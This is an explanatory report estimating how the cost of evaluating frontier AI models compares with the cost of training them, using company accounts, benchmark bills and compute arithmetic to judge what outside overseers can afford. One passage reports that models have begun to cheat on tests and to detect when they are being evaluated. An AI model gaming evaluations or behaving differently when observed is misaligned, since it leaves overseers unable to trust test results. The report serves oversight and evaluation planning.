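# Whether evaluating frontier AI models costs far less than training them

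## Training, testing and the ratio between their costs

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time, such as those that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell. Developers train these models by running a long computation on thousands of specialised chips, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Evaluating a model means testing what it can do, how it behaves and whether it is dangerous. Running a standard test once costs between tens of dollars and tens of thousands of dollars. This difference in cost matters for AI governance because the governments and international bodies that might check frontier models have far less money and far fewer chips than the companies that build them.

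### How a model is trained and run

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, to predict what comes next in a text. The text goes in as tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model trillions of tokens and adjusts the parameters after each batch to make its predictions slightly better.

Post-training then turns this text predictor into a useful product. The Chinese company DeepSeek describes a typical sequence in its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). After pretraining, DeepSeek made a separate specialist model for each of several fields, such as mathematics and coding. It first fine-tuned each specialist, which means training it further on a smaller, selected set of examples. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely.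 Finally, DeepSeek trained a single model to imitate all the specialists. Pretraining and post-training together make up the final training run, the computation that produces the released model.

Inference means running a trained model to get output. It has two stages, according to *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI. The model first reads all of its input in parallel and stores intermediate results for each token. It then writes its answer one token at a time, using the stored results. The parameters stay fixed throughout. Most tests of a finished model consist almost entirely of inference, so comparing their cost with the cost of training largely means comparing how much text the model processes in each.

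### Kinds of evaluation

The simplest evaluation is a fixed set of questions with known answers, which a program can mark. Testers can often make these sets much smaller. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article from the EvalEval Coalition, cites researchers who cut MMLU, an exam across academic subjects, from 14,000 questions to 100 with about 2% error.

Agent tasks are longer because the tester gives the model a goal and tools, such as a code terminal or a browser, and lets it work through many steps. The software that supplies the tools, memory and instructions is called the scaffold, and one complete try at a task is called an attempt. Shrinking these tests works much less well, and the best method in the EvalEval article saves a factor of 2 to 3.5. Some agent tasks require the model to train other models, so the test needs more chips in addition to those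 that run the model.

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, through better prompts, better scaffolds, larger budgets or fine-tuning. It matters for safety because a model that fails a dangerous task with a clumsy scaffold may pass with a good one, so a tester who skips elicitation learns only a lower limit on what the model can do. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal activity. Trials with people measure what a model enables them to do, for instance by comparing novices who attempt a laboratory task with and without its help. Little of the money for such trials goes on computing, and most goes on participants, staff and facilities.

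### Two claims about cost

People who call evaluation cheap may mean either of two things:

- (a) One evaluation of a frontier model costs far less than one training run.
- (b) An overseer, meaning any body outside the developer that must judge a model's safety, can therefore do its whole job on a small fraction of the developer's resources.

Claim (a) is easy to defend. Even the EvalEval article, which is about the rising cost of tests, concedes that evaluation "still looks like a rounding error" beside frontier training. There is a counterexample from well below the frontier. The Pythia project released 154 intermediate versions of each of 16 small models. Each test was cheap, but researchers noted that testing all 2,464 versions could cost more than the pretraining had.

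The first reason (b) does not follow from (a) is that an overseer needs to run many tests, repeatedly, on several versions of several developers' models. On one benchmark of customer-service tasks, an agent's success rate fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when testers required it to succeed in all eight runs, which cost eight times as much as one.

A test also has no fixed price, because models tend to score better when the tester lets them work longer. *Metrics of model ability* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, discusses this problem. A common practice is to report the score at the point where extra spending stops helping. If the score never levels off, the tester has to decide how much of the model's capability to pay to see. In a talk, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Ben Cottier of Epoch AI adds that an ability that is expensive to demonstrate today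 may soon be cheap for everyone, so an overseer that wants early warning has to pay for the demonstration while it is still expensive.

Test results may also be unreliable. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that models have begun to cheat more and to detect when they are being evaluated. Testers must then work out how a model that can detect a test would behave outside it. This requires researchers and new kinds of tests, and running the old tests more times would not help much.

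One consideration in favour of (b) is that a developer's resources far exceed the cost of its final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that these runs took 9.6% of what OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024, a category that also covers experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. A testing budget equal to a tenth of the cost of the final runs would have been about 1% of that total. So (b) may well be true, but that depends on how many tests an overseer needs, how long they run and how much of the work is not computing.

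### The arithmetic

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a standard rule of thumb for estimating computation. A model performs about 2N operations to read or write a token, where N is the number of active parameters, the ones it uses for each token. Each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. In many current models, only a small share of the parameters are active. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, has 1.6 trillion parameters and activates 49 billion of them per token.

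Training needs this forward pass and also a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations, or 4N, which brings the total to 6N per training token. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, uses the same count. For D training tokens and a test that uses T tokens:

- pretraining ≈ 6ND operations
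- test ≈ 2NT operations
- test ÷ pretraining ≈ 2NT ÷ 6ND = T/(3D)

Increasing the number of active parameters, N, does not by itself change the ratio, because doubling N doubles both the cost of testing the model and the cost of pretraining it on the same data.

If D is 20 trillion tokens and a test uses 1 billion, the test takes 1 billion ÷ 60 trillion, or about 1/60,000, of the pretraining computation. The 20 trillion is an assumption, because the leading American developers do not publish their token counts, but it is within the range other developers disclose. *Motif 3* (2026) reports about 12.5 trillion tokens, *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) reports 17 trillion, and DeepSeek reports 33 trillion for V4-Pro. Across that range, the same test would take between 1/99,000 and 1/37,500 of the pretraining computation.

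A billion tokens is a generous allowance for one test. According to the EvalEval article, OpenAI's o1-preview model used about 142 million tokens on the 75 machine-learning competitions of MLE-bench, an agent benchmark, so a billion would cover about seven such runs. Matching the pretraining computation would take 60 trillion tokens, the same number Epoch AI cites for one month's use by Meta's 85,000 employees.

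### What the formula leaves out

The rule of 2N operations per token leaves out attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the ones before it. Attention needs more operations per token as the context, the text the model has in view, grows longer. In the standard design that Kaplan and colleagues analysed, it needs as many operations as everything else combined once the context reaches 12 times the model's width. For an assumed width of 8,000, that is 96,000 tokens, which a long agent attempt can easily exceed. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of Nvidia's Blackwell chips can produce 20 billion output tokens a second for requests with 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million for requests with 128,000. Counting input tokens as well, the chips process a little over a third as many tokens per second in the long case. Newer designs reduce the extra computation. At a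 context of one million tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 27% as many operations per token as its predecessor, V3.2.

A larger correction comes from how well each activity uses the hardware. To write a single token, the chips must fetch the model's weights from memory, about 500 gigabytes in Epoch AI's example, and then do little arithmetic with them. Companies that serve models to the public answer many requests together, so each fetch serves all of them. In Epoch AI's idealised calculation, a rack of 72 chips has to serve about 870 users at once before arithmetic, rather than memory, limits its speed. An overseer that ran a few attempts on its own rack would leave most of the rack's capacity idle.

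Denain and Wu assume that pretraining achieves 15–35% of the chips' peak speed. For reinforcement learning, which consists largely of generating text, they assume 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix. Given these ranges, the penalty for generating text could be anywhere from none to more than thirtyfold. If, for illustration, pretraining achieves 25% and a test achieves 2.5%, the test costs ten times what the formula implies, or 1/6,000 of the cost of training.

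Caching lowers the cost of agent tests, so a raw token count can greatly overstate it. An agent sends its whole history back to the model at every step, and the operator can reuse stored results for the part that has not changed. According to figures DeepSeek disclosed in 2025, reproduced in Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6*, 56.3% of all input tokens came from such a cache. DeepSeek charged $0.14 per million for these tokens and $0.55 per million for uncached ones.

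Counting reinforcement learning also makes tests look cheaper relative to training, because 6ND covers only pretraining. Nobody outside the leading companies knows how much training compute it misses. In experiments with small chess-playing models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% to 28% as the total budget grew. Cursor, a maker of coding software, built its Composer 2.5 model on another company's open model and attributes 85% of the compute to additional training and reinforcement learning. If the remaining 15% is the original pretraining, 6ND covers only that 15%.

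An overseer usually pays the retail price that the developer charges outsiders per token, while the developer pays only for chips, power and the people who run them. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports from the company's filing for its stock-market listing that Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 against $5.6 billion of compute costs, a ratio of 2.08. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) points out that those costs include training new models, so the average ratio of price to the cost of serving customers must have been higher. In the third quarter the overall ratio fell to 1.72, according to the investor-research firm Sacra, mainly because Anthropic bought expensive short-term capacity. DeepSeek's 2025 figures imply a wider margin. Its service cost $87,072 a day to run and would have brought in $562,027 a day, about 6.5 times the cost, if it had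 billed every token at list price.

Prices also differ between developers far more than the formula implies. In spring 2026 a million output tokens cost $3.48 from DeepSeek V4 Pro, $25 from Claude Opus 4.7 and $30 from GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. Computing cost varies too, even for one model. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* puts the hardware owner's cost of a million output tokens at $0.10 on a recent Nvidia chip and $0.44 on an older one, at the same speed for each user.

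With the tenfold efficiency penalty and a retail markup of 2 to 6.5 times, the billion-token test costs roughly 1/3,000 to 1/900 as much as pretraining. This rough estimate ignores long contexts, caching and reinforcement learning. Claim (a) still holds by a wide margin. The margin for claim (b) is smaller, because at the high end of the range about 900 such tests would cost as much as pretraining.

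The formula also omits staff, who have to design the tasks, build the scaffolds, read the transcripts and measure how well people do on the same work. For RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering tasks, METR collected 71 attempts by human experts with a limit of eight hours each, or up to 568 hours of skilled work for the human baseline alone.

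## What it costs to train a frontier model

The largest final training run with a published cost estimate is that of Grok 4, at about $500 million. Elon Musk's company xAI released the model in July 2025. OpenAI spent roughly ten times as much, $5 billion, on research and development compute in 2024. People use "the cost of training" for both, and a test looks ten times cheaper when compared with the research and development figure than with the final run. Both numbers are outsiders' estimates, because leading developers rarely publish what a model cost.

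### Pricing a final run

The standard method comes from *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), in which Cottier, Rahman and colleagues estimated costs for 45 models, each among the ten most compute-intensive of its time. For each model they established, or guessed from press reports, which chips the developer used, how many and for how long. They then amortised the hardware, counting only the part of its value that the training run used up. A company that trains on its chips for three months still owns them afterwards, so only a fraction of the purchase price counts towards the run. They added the costs of servers, networking equipment and electricity.

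A simpler method multiplies the chip-hours by the price of renting the same chips from a cloud provider. This gives estimates about twice as high on average, and Cottier and colleagues think they overstate the cost for the many developers that own their hardware. The rental figure is still useful for comparing training with testing, because comparing the retail price of a test with an owner's cost of training makes testing look about twice as expensive, relative to training, as it would if both were priced at retail.

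Neither method includes the cost of staff. For four models (GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and OPT-175B, Meta's replication of GPT-3), Cottier and colleagues therefore added the cost of computing for experiments and research staff's pay, including company shares, from the first experiments to publication. Hardware made up 47–67% of the total, staff 29–49% and energy 2–6%.

Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of final training runs had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, and they projected runs costing more than $1 billion by 2027. That growth rate now looks too low. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard last updated in November, puts the growth in training costs at 3.5 times a year. Two other trends on the dashboard support a similar figure. Training computation for frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020, and the performance of AI chips per dollar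 has grown about 1.49 times a year since 2023. Dividing the first rate by the second gives cost growth of about 3.4 times a year.

### Estimates for particular models

Epoch AI also publishes estimates for individual models, in 2023 dollars, using the amortisation method. The last column below is the cost divided by the number of operations, which is approximate because Epoch AI rounds the costs to one significant figure.

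| Model | Released | Operations | Cost of final run | Cost per 10¹⁸ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | $2 million | $6.50 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $40 million | $1.90 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | $50 million | $1.30 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | $500 million | $1.00 |

Grok 4 took about 24 times as many operations as GPT-4 and cost about 12 times as much.

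No model released in 2026 has a cost in this table. According to Epoch AI, Grok 4 was still the largest known training run a year after its release. *The price of the frontier*, Poleg's chart of the same database up to July 2026, likewise shows a record about ten times GPT-4's cost. The lack of a newer record probably reflects secrecy more than a halt in growth. If the record has kept growing by a factor of 2.4 to 3.5 a year since Grok 4, the most expensive final training run of late 2026 cost between $1.7 billion and $3 billion. That extrapolation starts from a single model, which may have been unusually expensive for its date, so $500 million is the safer figure, though it is more likely to be too low than too high for the largest runs of 2026.

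Many important models cost much less to train than the record. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train", and Epoch AI reports a similar statement about its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For the larger Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, Epoch AI guesses that training took 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ operations. At Grok 4's cost per operation, that would cost $50 million to $200 million.

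### The research behind the final run

A developer has to find out what works before it commits to a final training run. To see how much of the spending goes to this work, Denain and Wu compared what OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai spent on final runs with their total spending on research and development compute. MiniMax and Z.ai are smaller Chinese developers that had to disclose their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

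| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The totals for MiniMax and Z.ai come from their listing documents. Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final runs, which they did by converting operations into dollars:

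- chip-hours = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600)
- cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of the chip's peak speed that a run achieves. For most models they assumed Nvidia's H800 chip, with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. They drew utilisation and price at random from their assumed ranges 50,000 times to see how much the estimate could vary. Because companies pay for research some months before a model comes out, they matched each period's spending with the models released one quarter later.

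The estimated cost of training Grok 4 depends heavily on the assumed utilisation and price. At 25% utilisation and $2.25 per chip-hour, each H800 would complete about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ operations an hour, so a run of Grok 4's size would take 560 million chip-hours and cost $1.26 billion, two and a half times Epoch AI's amortised estimate for the same run. The estimate ranges from $600 million under the most favourable assumptions (35% and $1.50) to $2.8 billion under the least favourable (15% and $3.00).

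MiniMax's share is the least certain of the three. About 40% of its estimated training cost comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers the share to about 12%, but that is too low because the total still includes the research behind them. Two Epoch AI publications also give inconsistent totals for MiniMax. Denain and Wu give $141 million for four quarters, while Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending gives $142 million for the last three of those quarters alone. If the second figure is right, MiniMax's yearly total was higher and its share for final runs was lower. Z.ai's share may also be too high, because its $216 million covers only computing bought from other companies, not the hardware it owns.

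These are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for more than 9.6% of the operations OpenAI performed for research and development, because experiments lose more chip time to failed jobs, debugging and waiting, and so perform fewer operations per dollar.

The evidence for frontier developers comes from one company in one year. A tenth is a reasonable working figure for the final training run's share of research and development compute, but that share can change quickly. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI used less compute for the final run of GPT-5 than for that of the earlier GPT-4.5 because it could gain more from improving post-training than from a bigger run. Yet OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so judging its resources by the latest final run would have wrongly suggested that they had shrunk.

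### What the company accounts add

The most recent accounts are Anthropic's, which the company made public on October 26 in its filing for a stock-market listing, *Form S-1* (2026). Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). In the third quarter alone, this expense was nearly $10 billion. In all of 2023, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026).

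Only the part of these totals spent on creating models counts as a training cost. Using press reports, Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 research and development compute cost $4.1 billion and compute for serving customers cost $2.7 billion, so research and development took about 60% of compute spending. Epoch AI calls its estimate "somewhat speculative".

The 60% shouldn't be applied to 2026, because Anthropic's revenue has grown much faster than its compute spending. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, calculates from the filing that Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. In Epoch AI's estimate for 2025, serving customers alone cost 60 cents per dollar of revenue. At that rate, serving would have cost $9.8 billion in the first half of 2026, more than Anthropic's entire compute expense,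 so it must have become cheaper per dollar of revenue. If it cost 20 to 40 cents per dollar, which is an assumption, then $2.4 billion to $5.7 billion was left for research and training in those six months. Even the low end would be nearly five times the cost of Grok 4's final run.

Compute is also about half of what Anthropic spends. Parekh reports an operating loss of $693 million for the half-year, which implies operating costs of about $17 billion, of which about $8 billion went to things other than compute and infrastructure. The $8 billion includes staff, but also sales and other business expenses unrelated to making models.

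The journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's 2025 accounts public, and the Financial Times verified them. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter analysis, summarises them as showing revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Close to half of the costs went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing. If the projection of $9 billion for research and development compute was right, it made up about a quarter of total costs. This share is approximate because it compares a projection with audited accounts.

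Staff costs are clearest at the two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. According to Epoch AI's breakdown, MiniMax spent $48 million on staff in the first three quarters of 2025, and Z.ai spent $72 million in the first half. Each figure is a little over a third of what the company spent on research and development compute in the same period. The staff figures cover all employees, not just researchers.

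Headcount at the American companies is harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives revenue per employee, as of May 2026, as roughly $14 million at Anthropic and $6.5 million at OpenAI. Dividing Anthropic's annualised revenue by $14 million gives about 1,300 employees using revenue from the first quarter of 2026 and about 3,300 using revenue from the second. The same calculation for OpenAI, using 2025 revenue, gives about 2,000, which will be too low if its revenue has grown since. An unknown share of these employees do technical work on models, so a leading developer probably has hundreds or low thousands of researchers. A government could in principle match that number more easily than it could match the chips.

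Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using 10–15% of the world's operational AI computing power at the end of 2025. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spend between $542 billion and $567 billion on compute and infrastructure, under contracts that in some cases run for as long as 20 years.

### Which figure to use

Suppose an overseer spends $50 million a year on testing. The amount is arbitrary and serves only to show how the comparison moves.

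| Compared with | Amount | $50 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Final run of Grok 4, 2025 | $500 million | 10% |
| Anthropic's R&D compute, 2025 | $4.1 billion | 1.2% |
| OpenAI's R&D compute, 2024 | $5 billion | 1% |
| All of OpenAI's costs, 2025 | $34 billion | 0.15% |
| All of Anthropic's compute, at the yearly rate of the third quarter of 2026 | about $40 billion | 0.13% |

The cost of testing a model should be compared with the cost of its final training run, because a developer would pay for each once per model if a rule required testing before release. If the required tests cost $5 million, they would add 1% to the cost of a run like Grok 4's, but about 17% to the cost of a $30 million run, which is roughly what Amodei's remark implies for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The cheaper model might need just as many tests, because the need for testing depends on what a model can do rather than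 its cost.

This comparison works less well when several products share one pretraining run. A developer can post-train an existing model further and release it as a new version for a small part of the original training cost. The new version's abilities may have changed enough that the overseer has to test it again, at about the same cost as the first time.

Research and development compute is the better figure for judging whether an overseer can keep up with a developer. It includes the compute used for models the developer never releases, some of which an overseer may also want to examine. The developer's own safety researchers can use it too. If they find that a certain kind of fine-tuning brings out a dangerous ability, they may have enough chips to repeat the work on every new model, while an overseer with 1% of that compute has to choose what to examine.

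This figure arguably exaggerates what an overseer needs, because most research spending goes on finding out how to build a better model, which an overseer does not have to do. Denain and Wu argue that competitors behind the frontier can also skip many experiments, by learning from publications and rumours or by training on a leading model's output. According to Anthropic, MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for such training. MiniMax's total for research and development compute was less than 3% of OpenAI's. The evidence that followers save on experiments is thin, since Z.ai devoted about the same share to final runs as OpenAI did. But an overseer with a legal right to see a developer's results would be better placed than any competitor, because it could start from what the developer already knows about the model. It would still need independent research, and the compute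 to do it, to find dangers that the developer has not looked for.

Total company spending, which includes the cost of serving customers, is the least useful of the three measures for judging how much testing is enough, but it does show what a developer could afford. A fee of 1% of Anthropic's compute expense at its third-quarter rate would raise about $400 million a year, nearly the cost of Grok 4's final training run.

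These comparisons go out of date quickly. You finds that compute spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold a year at OpenAI. At those rates, a testing budget fixed in dollars would shrink in two years to a sixteenth of its present share of Anthropic's compute spending and a ninth of its share of OpenAI's. That would do little harm if the price of an adequate set of tests also stayed the same.

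## The price of running a set of tests

The price of an adequate set of tests has changed since 2022. Testers have moved from short exam questions to agent tasks that can cost tens of dollars per attempt, and they keep replacing tests that models already do well on with harder ones. Running a standard set once still costs very little compared with training, but the cost multiplies when a tester repeats attempts, tries several scaffolds or looks for rare failures.

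### What goes into the bill

Most of the cost is a product of six numbers, with grading added at the end:

- running cost = tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token × scaffolds × model versions
- total cost = running cost + grading

Developers charge different prices for input, cached input and output tokens, so the tester works out the cost of each kind and adds up the results.

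Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, publishes most of these numbers for its Intelligence Index, a combined score from nine tests. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the nine tests contain 5,156 tasks. The firm gives a model one attempt at each of 3,000 factual questions but five attempts at each of 40 physics problems, and the total comes to 6,252 attempts. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 used 28.3 billion input tokens and 275 million output tokens on the index at its highest effort setting, as Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the prices: $40 per million output tokens, $8 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million for input read from a cache. If all the input came from the cache, the bill would be:

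- output: 275 million tokens × $40 per million = $11,000
- input: 28.3 billion tokens × $0.20 per million = $5,660
- total: about $16,700

That figure is a minimum, because the model has to process each piece of text once before it can reuse the stored results. Each 1% of the input that Anthropic bills at full price adds about $2,200. The total would be about $39,000 if a tenth of the input were uncached, and $237,000 without any caching. The $39,000 total is about 1/13,000 of the estimated cost of Grok 4's final training run. The nine tests average about 3 billion tokens each, three times the allowance in the earlier calculation, though most of those tokens are probably cached input, which needs little new computation.

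The same tests cost very different amounts on different models. Among ten leading models in October 2026, the average cost per task ranged from $0.96 for GPT-6.1 Terra to $13.04 for Claude Fable 5.1, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). (The average is weighted by each test's share of the index, so multiplying it by the number of tasks does not give the total bill.) The cost also depends on the developer's prices. Anthropic cut its price for cached input from $1 to $0.25 per million tokens with Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis (2026) calculated that, without this cut, testing the model on the September version of the index would have cost $5.16 per task instead of $3.76.

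Scaffolds affect both the number of runs and the price of each. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes a $22,000 comparison in which the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold between agent set-ups. Spending more does not reliably produce better results. On a benchmark of web tasks, one combination of scaffold and model cost $1,577 and succeeded 40% of the time, while another cost $171 and succeeded 42%. A tester who does not know in advance which combination works best has to pay to run several.

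The number of versions can grow quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol after seven days. OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Sol seven weeks later. Anyone who wanted current results for this one product line had to run the tests three times in eight weeks.

Grading costs almost nothing when a program can check the answer, but it can cost more than the attempt when another model has to judge a long piece of work. On PaperBench, in which agents replicate research papers, an attempt at one paper cost about $400. Grading it cost $66 with a small model as judge and would have cost about $830 with a stronger one.

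### From question sets to agents

Stanford's HELM (2022) was a collection of question sets covering 42 scenarios. Testing a commercial model on all of them cost between $85 and $10,926 in fees, and testing an open model took 540 to 4,200 chip-hours. The total for 30 models was roughly $100,000.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that runs agents under standard conditions, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts by 9 models on 9 benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service. An independent reproduction cost about $46,000. The average was $1.84 per attempt, but costs varied widely. One run of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, cost from $7.80 to $2,829 depending on the model and scaffold.

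Newer agent benchmarks cost more per attempt. *EarthVerse* (Cui, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 405 investigations of natural disasters, in which the agent has to choose among about 34 data files and reconcile the ones that disagree. A full evaluation of one frontier model cost more than $2,500. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) asked nine models to prove 341 statements from advanced mathematics in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The limit was $200 per attempt, and the 3,069 attempts cost $125,606 in total.

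| Tests | Models | Attempts | Total cost | Cost per model | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM, 2022 | 30 | – | about $100,000 | $3,300 | – |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard, original campaign | 9 | 21,730 | about $40,000 | $4,400 | $1.84 |
| EarthVerse, August 2026 | 1 | 405 | over $2,500 | over $2,500 | over $6 |
| AutoformBench, November 2026 | 9 | 3,069 | $125,606 | $14,000 | $41 |
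| Intelligence Index on Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 1 | 6,252 | at least $16,700 | at least $16,700 | at least $2.70 |

The Intelligence Index looks cheap per attempt because 4,500 of its attempts are single questions. If the 1,752 attempts in which the model uses tools accounted for the whole minimum bill, they would average about $9.50 each.

In AutoformBench, 61.8% of the money went on failed attempts. A failed attempt cost $57 on average, compared with $28 for a successful one. An agent that finds a valid proof can stop, while one that doesn't may continue until it runs out of budget, and the software prompted agents that gave up early to keep trying. The 59 statements that no model proved cost almost $30,000, but this spending was useful because it provided the evidence that they were too hard for all nine models at that budget. Tests for dangerous abilities will likewise cost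 the most when the model fails them, which is the result an overseer hopes for.

### Why bills rise while prices fall

In *The Price of Progress* (2026), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues combined token counts from Epoch AI's test runs with archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They studied GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions; a mock AIME mathematics competition; and SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix bugs in real software. Among models that offered a better score or a lower price than earlier ones, the cost of reaching a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA-Diamond and 11.7-fold on AIME. The central estimate for SWE-bench Verified was a 4.7-fold fall, but with only 13 data points, the plausible range ran from a rise of nearly 50% to a 32-fold fall.

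Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. Both trends can hold because the best models are larger and write much more text before they answer. If the price of a given amount of work falls to a tenth but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much work, the record score costs ten times as much. The average cost of running a benchmark, across all the models in the data, stayed flat or rose.

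The range of 3 to 18 is uncertain, since only five to seven models per benchmark set a record. The data also leave out the newer and longer agent tests, which may have made bills rise faster. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training the best models has grown 3.5-fold a year. If the range is roughly right, the price of testing them has grown about as fast or faster, so the gap between the two will not widen unless one of these trends changes.

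According to *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, Artificial Analysis spent $109 in early 2025 to run seven benchmarks on GPT-4o and $2,767 to run them on o1, one of the first models to reason at length before answering. The o1 bill was 25 times larger because o1 produced eight times as much output at about three times the price. By November 2026, running Artificial Analysis's tests on Claude Fable 5.2 cost at least six times as much as the o1 bill, although the tests had changed completely.

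Changing the tests can raise the cost of an evaluation even when the model stays the same. Evaluating GPT-6 Astra on the index cost $3,013.30 in September 2026, or $1.67 per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)*. The cost per task was $3.26 by the end of that month and $6.24 in late October. OpenAI had not changed the model's list price, but Artificial Analysis had replaced older tests with longer agent tasks and removed questions that the best models always answered correctly, including 30 of the 70 problems in its physics test.

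Three weeks later, GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score at about 15% of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). So it is getting cheaper for an overseer to check whether a new model can do what an earlier leading model could. Finding the limits of the newest model is getting more expensive, because that requires the hardest tests and the most expensive models.

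### Cutting the number of tasks

Testers can often use far fewer questions because large sets are more precise than most comparisons require. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n), which measures how much the score would vary by chance with a different selection of questions. At a score of 50%, the standard error is 0.4 percentage points with 14,000 questions and 4.2 points with 140. Cutting the set a hundredfold makes the error only ten times larger, and two models that are 20 points apart will almost always stay in the same order on the smaller set.

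Testers can lower the price further by keeping only the most informative questions. They can use many models' past answers to estimate how hard each question is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, went from 29,000 examples to 180 in this way. For HELM, Perlitz and colleagues found that 100 to 200 times less computing gave nearly the same ranking. They then designed a procedure that gives every model a small test and tests only the leading candidates more thoroughly.

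Agent benchmarks have far fewer tasks to cut. CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published results, has 45 papers, and a common short version of SWE-bench has 50 tasks. At a score of 50%, the standard error is 7 points with 50 tasks and would be 11 with 20. Past results are also a poorer guide to which tasks to keep, because an agent may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, or pass with one scaffold and fail with another. The saving of 2 to 3.5 times in the EvalEval article comes from a method that keeps only tasks that earlier agents passed 30–70% of the time. There is no general way to shrink tests in which the model has to train other models.

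AutoformBench shows how a saving of this size comes from dropping tasks that do not separate the models. All nine models proved 129 of its 341 statements, and none proved another 59. Dropping those 188 tasks would leave 153, a 2.2-fold saving.

But selecting tasks based on earlier models' results can hide what a new model can do. GPT-6 Astra proved 66 statements that the other eight models could not prove. A tester who had selected tasks using those eight models' results would have dropped all 66 as too hard, and so missed nearly a quarter of the statements Astra proved. The ranking would have been the same, with Astra first. However, an overseer needs to know what a model can do, and a new ability would first appear on tasks that every earlier model failed.

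A tester also can't save money by turning an agent task into a single question. When Arnal and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol all the material for 230 of the tasks in one request, without tools or a chance to revise, it proved 6 of them, compared with 163 when it worked as an agent.

### Repeated attempts and rare failures

Running each attempt eight times would raise the cost of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's campaign from $40,000 to about $320,000. Repeats reveal more on some tests than on others. On the customer-service benchmark mentioned earlier, agents often failed repeat attempts at tasks they had passed once. In AutoformBench, Arnal and colleagues could afford repeats for only two models on 72 tasks, and each model got the same result in all three runs on 69 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol proved 43 or 44 statements in each run, and 45 different statements over the three runs combined.

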